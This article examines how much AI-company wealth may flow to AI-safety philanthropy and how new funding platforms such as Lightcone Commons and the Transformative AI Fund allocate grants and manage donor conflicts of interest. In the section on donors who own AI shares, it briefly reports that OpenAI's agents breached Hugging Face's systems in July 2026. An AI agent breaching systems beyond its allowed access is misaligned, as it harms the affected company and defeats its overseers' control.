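Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known estimate in May 2026. She put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Paying out 10% of that each year would mean $37 billion in annual giving. She thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Reaching $100 billion from doubled assets would require paying out about 13.5% a year. Americans give around $600 billion a year to all charities, so her range would add 6% to 17% to that total.

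The payout rate is the weakest of these assumptions. In the Asterisk debate *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that giving rates even among the wealthy have stayed at about 1% to 1.5% a year. American private foundations must pay out 5%. The table shows yearly giving at different rates. In the first row the assets lose 80% of their value, and in the last row they double.

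| Assets | Paying out 1.5% | Paying out 5% | Paying out 10% | Paying out 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $74B | $1.1B | $3.7B | $7.4B | $10B |
| $370B | $5.6B | $18.5B | $37B | $50B |
| $740B | $11B | $37B | $74B | $100B |

Reich worries that wealth advisers will steer new donors into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout and whose managers earn fees on the money left in them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, answered that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average includes both people who empty their accounts within a few years and people who leave the money in them for a lifetime.

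The OpenAI Foundation's plans are better evidence about the early years. It has committed to spend at least $1 billion over a year on curing diseases, on jobs, on protecting society against risks from AI and on other programmes (OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). That is about 0.5% of its stake. The rate will probably rise as the new foundation hires people, but it would have to rise about twentyfold to match Ransohoff's assumption.

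John McIntire, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, rejects the calculation. He argues that nobody could verify the valuations Ransohoff used, $850 billion for OpenAI and $900 billion for Anthropic, and that promoters inflate such numbers to attract investors. He cites WeWork, an office-rental company that had a private valuation of $47 billion and went public at about $9 billion. He adds that nobody knows what share of the money the owners will give away.

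Anthropic's listing has weakened McIntire's objection about valuations, since the market price was two-thirds higher than the figure he distrusted. The objection still applies to OpenAI as long as its shares do not trade publicly. McIntire is right about the fraction that donors will give, because the only evidence is a set of promises, and the largest one by individuals is revocable.

Pollard reports that AI shares were volatile when Anthropic listed, with borrowing costs high and the chip maker Nvidia in recent turmoil. This has not yet undermined Ransohoff's estimate. About $150 billion of the assets she counted came from Anthropic. If that part rose with Anthropic's value and OpenAI's value did not change, the total at the listing price would be $470 billion, and 10% of it would be $47 billion. Anthropic's shares would have to fall 40% from the listing price to bring that 10% back to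 $37 billion. But most employees cannot give until spring, and the value of their gifts will depend on the share price then.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asked several people in October how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. One of them passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher (Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). A 10% chance of an 80% loss lowers the expected value by only 8%, but the loss itself would be serious for a charity that had hired staff on the strength of next year's gifts. Chen also suspects that much of the wealth of Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, who already fund much of the field, depends on AI.

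One respondent thought a crash might do little harm because money would then be worth much less to the field. TNW argues instead that the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. The effect would depend largely on why the shares fell. If AI had stopped improving, there would be less to fear and more time to prepare. If investors had given up on profits while the systems kept improving, the field would have the same problem and much less money.

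### How the S-process splits a bill

Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley usually want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes, and avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can normally have only two of these unless they hand the choice of grants to an organisation like Coefficient. Berger expects new donors to defer to existing organisations for well under half of the money.

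Lightcone Commons, the platform that Habryka opened in July 2026, lets donors choose whom to defer to. It uses the S-process, a method that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund developed with others and has used for years. Evaluators read applications and state how much good an extra dollar would do for each project at each level of funding. An evaluator might value the first $100,000 for project A at 10 points a dollar and the next $100,000 at 4, and value project B's first $100,000 at 6. If there were $250,000 to allocate based on these values, the first $100,000 would go to A, the next $100,000 to B, and the last $50,000 to A.

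Funders make the same kind of list, but they can put evaluators on it as well as projects. A funder might send the first $1 million wherever one evaluator recommends, then divide the next $1 million between that evaluator's recommendations and another's. The software works down all the lists together. Under the rule in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

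Suppose one funder is giving $15 million in a round and another is giving $5 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000. The larger funder supplies three-quarters of the money in the round, so it pays $75,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should receive only $60,000, they split the first $60,000 in the same proportion, with the larger funder paying $45,000 and the smaller one $15,000. The larger funder then pays the remaining $40,000 alone, for a total of $85,000.

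This partly solves the giver's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each hope that the other will pay. The smaller funder could still leave the project off its list, let the larger one pay the full $100,000, and save $25,000 for something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has evaluated applications in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system a little, but he thinks they cannot do it without everyone noticing. That may be true among a dozen funders who know one another, but it seems less likely among hundreds of strangers.

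The rule also displaces some money. Suppose one funder has $15 million, another has $5 million, and they agree only on projects costing $8 million. The larger funder pays $6 million of the shared cost and has $9 million left for projects that only it wants, while the smaller one pays $2 million and has $3 million left. If the smaller funder then raises its budget to $15 million, each pays $4 million towards the shared projects and has $11 million left. Of the extra $10 million, $8 million goes to projects that only the funder who added it wants, and $2 million in effect goes to projects that only the other funder wants.

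### The Survival and Flourishing Fund under strain

Tallinn's fund has repeatedly exceeded its funding forecasts. One round distributed $21.29 million, including $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants had recommended, against an estimate of $9 million to $21 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund). The fund distributed $19.86 million in its 2024 round, when it had expected at most $15 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For 2026 it advertised a main round of $14 million to $28 million, according to Granted AI, but recommended $63 million after Moskovitz joined.

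The evaluators' time did not grow at the same rate. The fund requires every evaluator to become familiar with every application. Mowshowitz's group had more than 200 applications in 2026, and each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

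Lightcone Commons drops that requirement. Evaluators can stay within the subjects they know, and staff give each application an initial rating of one to five stars before the evaluators see it. This should improve judgements of the projects that somebody reads closely, but it also lets staff influence which projects those are. A commenter on Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* asked how far the staff's own criteria would steer the money.

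### Lightcone Commons' first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with another round every three months. These were the funders' provisional plans in July.

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| ARM Fund | about $2M |
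| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $0.3M |
| Total | about $24.3M |

Tallinn's condition gave the others a reason to join, but it also made his money depend on Moskovitz's. Without Moskovitz, the other funders had promised about $9.3 million, slightly too little to secure Tallinn's $10 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz together accounted for more than 60% of the planned money, and both already funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The new platform therefore began by giving existing funders more evaluators to choose from, though the anonymous donors may be new to the field.

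The confirmed evaluators included Mowshowitz, Habryka, Parikh, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their recommendations. This pays them for work that many people do unpaid, but it also gives them a reason to court funders. Habryka created the platform, picks most of the evaluators and is one himself, so donors who want a check on his judgement may want to bring their own evaluator.

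Funders on Lightcone Commons can't veto one another's grants, so the platform protects unusual ideas but is poor at stopping dangerous ones. Funders can read most of one another's evaluations before they commit, so a funder considering a risky project will often see the objections. This reduces but does not remove the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one overoptimistic funder will support a harmful project that the others would reject.

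The platform also has rules to guard against unpaid pledges like those FTX left behind. Funders lock in their amounts at the end of a round and must pay within two months. Anyone who fails to pay is permanently barred, and Habryka will look for someone to replace the money. The ban would not have helped against a bankrupt funder, but the short delay limits how much money a grantee can be waiting for.

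Some projects need money before a round finishes, so a funder can give trusted people a budget to make grants immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into that person's budget. Applications for the first round were due August 23, with answers expected around October 23. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the typical wait to two or three weeks.

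By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and posted a report on them. The useful test will be whether, after a year or two, the evaluators can point to good projects that Coefficient's staff had passed over.

### The Transformative AI Fund

Lightcone Commons is open to people who give at least $100,000 a year. Smaller donors can give to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened in August 2026 with about $1 million from the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining balance. Anyone can apply to the fund at any time, and it aims to pay for the early stages of new projects.

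Most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants will be under $150,000. EA Funds expects few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million, because established organisations can turn to larger funders. The money will go mainly to AI safety research, AI governance, forecasting and efforts to bring people into the field. A small minority of grants may concern digital sentience or how to make a world with advanced AI go well. The fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where AI is involved, because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them.

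Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time. EA Funds planned to hire a second person to work mostly on grants. It modelled this staffing on its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised much more money after Karolina Sarek began leading it full-time. Parikh, who thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they pay for, advises the new fund and is also a part-time evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Full-time and part-time grantmakers will now judge many similar applications, so donors should eventually be able to compare the two approaches fairly.

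A full-time team ought to answer applicants faster than the Long-Term Future Fund did. EA Funds declined to promise a response time until it could meet one, which is wise given the old fund's record on its eight-week promise. It will list most grants in a public database, include private ones in its totals, and report every quarter, with the first report promised by the end of 2026. It asked donors to judge the new fund by those reports.

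The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $500,000 a month from 2023 to 2024. At that pace, the starting $1 million would last two months. At the old fund's average grant size, it would pay for 23 grants.

### Whether organisations are scarcer than money

EA Funds justifies the new fund by arguing that organisations are now scarcer than money. The field has many fellowships and courses that train people but few programmes that help them start organisations, and a large donor cannot give $10 million to an organisation that nobody has founded. A first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Ransohoff's *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* makes a similar case, and she thinks the 12 to 18 months after its publication will largely determine whether the field is ready.

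As a rough estimate, the field might need 100 new organisations that each spend $10 million a year to spend another $1 billion a year. If one new project in ten grows to that size, which is a guess and probably a generous one, the field has to start 1,000 projects. At $100,000 each, they would cost $100 million, and the Transformative AI Fund's starting money would pay for ten. Existing organisations could spend some of the billion, though few can double in size every year without lowering their standards.

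Several grantmakers still say they are short of money. Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his 2026 choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had. The nuclear consortium funded about 8% of the proposals it found promising. EA Funds is asking for donations and says the field could use several times its $1 million.

Both views can be right because they describe different amounts of money. Today a good project that needs $100,000 can easily fail to find it. At $37 billion a year, or even a tenth of that, the field would run out of organisations to fund long before it ran out of money. Berger concludes that donors who have cash now should spend faster, partly to build groups that can use the money that comes later.

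The plan's supporters rarely discuss the risk that the new donors will give less than expected, leaving hundreds of young organisations to compete for the same few funders, much as FTX's grantees did after its collapse. Small first grants limit the damage, since a pilot that closes after six months affects few people. Signing long leases and hiring large teams in anticipation of the money would be riskier.

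### Donors who own shares in the companies under scrutiny

Donors with shares in AI companies lose money if governments restrict those companies, and some of the groups asking for grants want such restrictions. If an AI company employee has $10 million of shares and plans to give away 80% of them, a strict law that halves the share price costs the employee $1 million and the employee's chosen charities $4 million. Even an unselfish donor therefore has a reason to oppose the law, and may sincerely believe that the lost gifts would do more good than the law.

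Such a donor might pay for technical research and avoid campaigners who want to pause AI development, which is the donor's choice. It would be more serious if others adjusted in advance. Campaigners might soften their demands in the hope of a grant. Grantmakers with clients at AI companies might stop recommending the campaigners to anyone, because those clients know that one donor's gift can free another donor's money for other uses. Members of the effective altruism movement have raised both worries, and McIntire predicts that applicants generally will not dare to disagree with the people who allocate the money. Longview should take these worries seriously because its donors increasingly work at technology and AI companies.

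A group's funding sources also affect public trust. The European groups that helped draft the AI Act's code of practice needed to look independent of any single interest. If most of a group's money came from Anthropic's staff, a rival company could call it Anthropic's lobbying arm.

One reply is that critics of AI companies need only some of the money to be independent, not most of it. If AI company employees pay for research that other funders would have supported, those funders have more left for campaigners. In the earlier example, $2 million of the extra $10 million ended up helping projects that only the other funder wanted. The argument fails if the other large funders also hold AI shares, as Chen suspects they do. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away their Anthropic stake, so they no longer have a personal interest in it, but whichever charity received the shares may now have one.

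Berger replies that philanthropy can scrutinise AI companies faster than governments can. A good example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient, whose money came mainly from a Facebook fortune. Berger told an interviewer that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", according to TNW. The example shows that a charity can investigate an AI company when the charity's main funder got its money elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if OpenAI shareholders were paying for the investigation.

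The safeguards adopted so far are mostly transparency measures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations, and the Transformative AI Fund plans to publish most of its grants. Lightcone Commons' ban on vetoes helps more, because a funder who owns shares in AI companies cannot stop others from supporting a campaign against those companies. But that funder can still choose to defer only to evaluators who dislike such campaigns. In the first round, about a fifth of the planned money came from two anonymous funders, so applicants could not tell whether those funders owned shares in AI companies.

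Some members of the movement have proposed that organisations disclose how much of their funding comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, and that people who work in the field disclose their own investments. Disclosing funding would take little effort and would help readers decide how much weight to give a group's policy advice. Disclosing personal investments is harder to enforce and would expose private finances, so it makes most sense for evaluators and fund managers.

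Selling the shares early would do more than disclosure. A donor can move them into a donor-advised fund, which can sell them without the donor paying tax on the gain and invest the proceeds outside AI. The charities' funding would then no longer depend on Anthropic's or OpenAI's share price. The donor would still have a personal interest in any shares kept back. Reich's objection that money could sit in these accounts for years would also remain, but a delay does less harm when the money's value no longer depends on the companies the grantees are supposed to watch.
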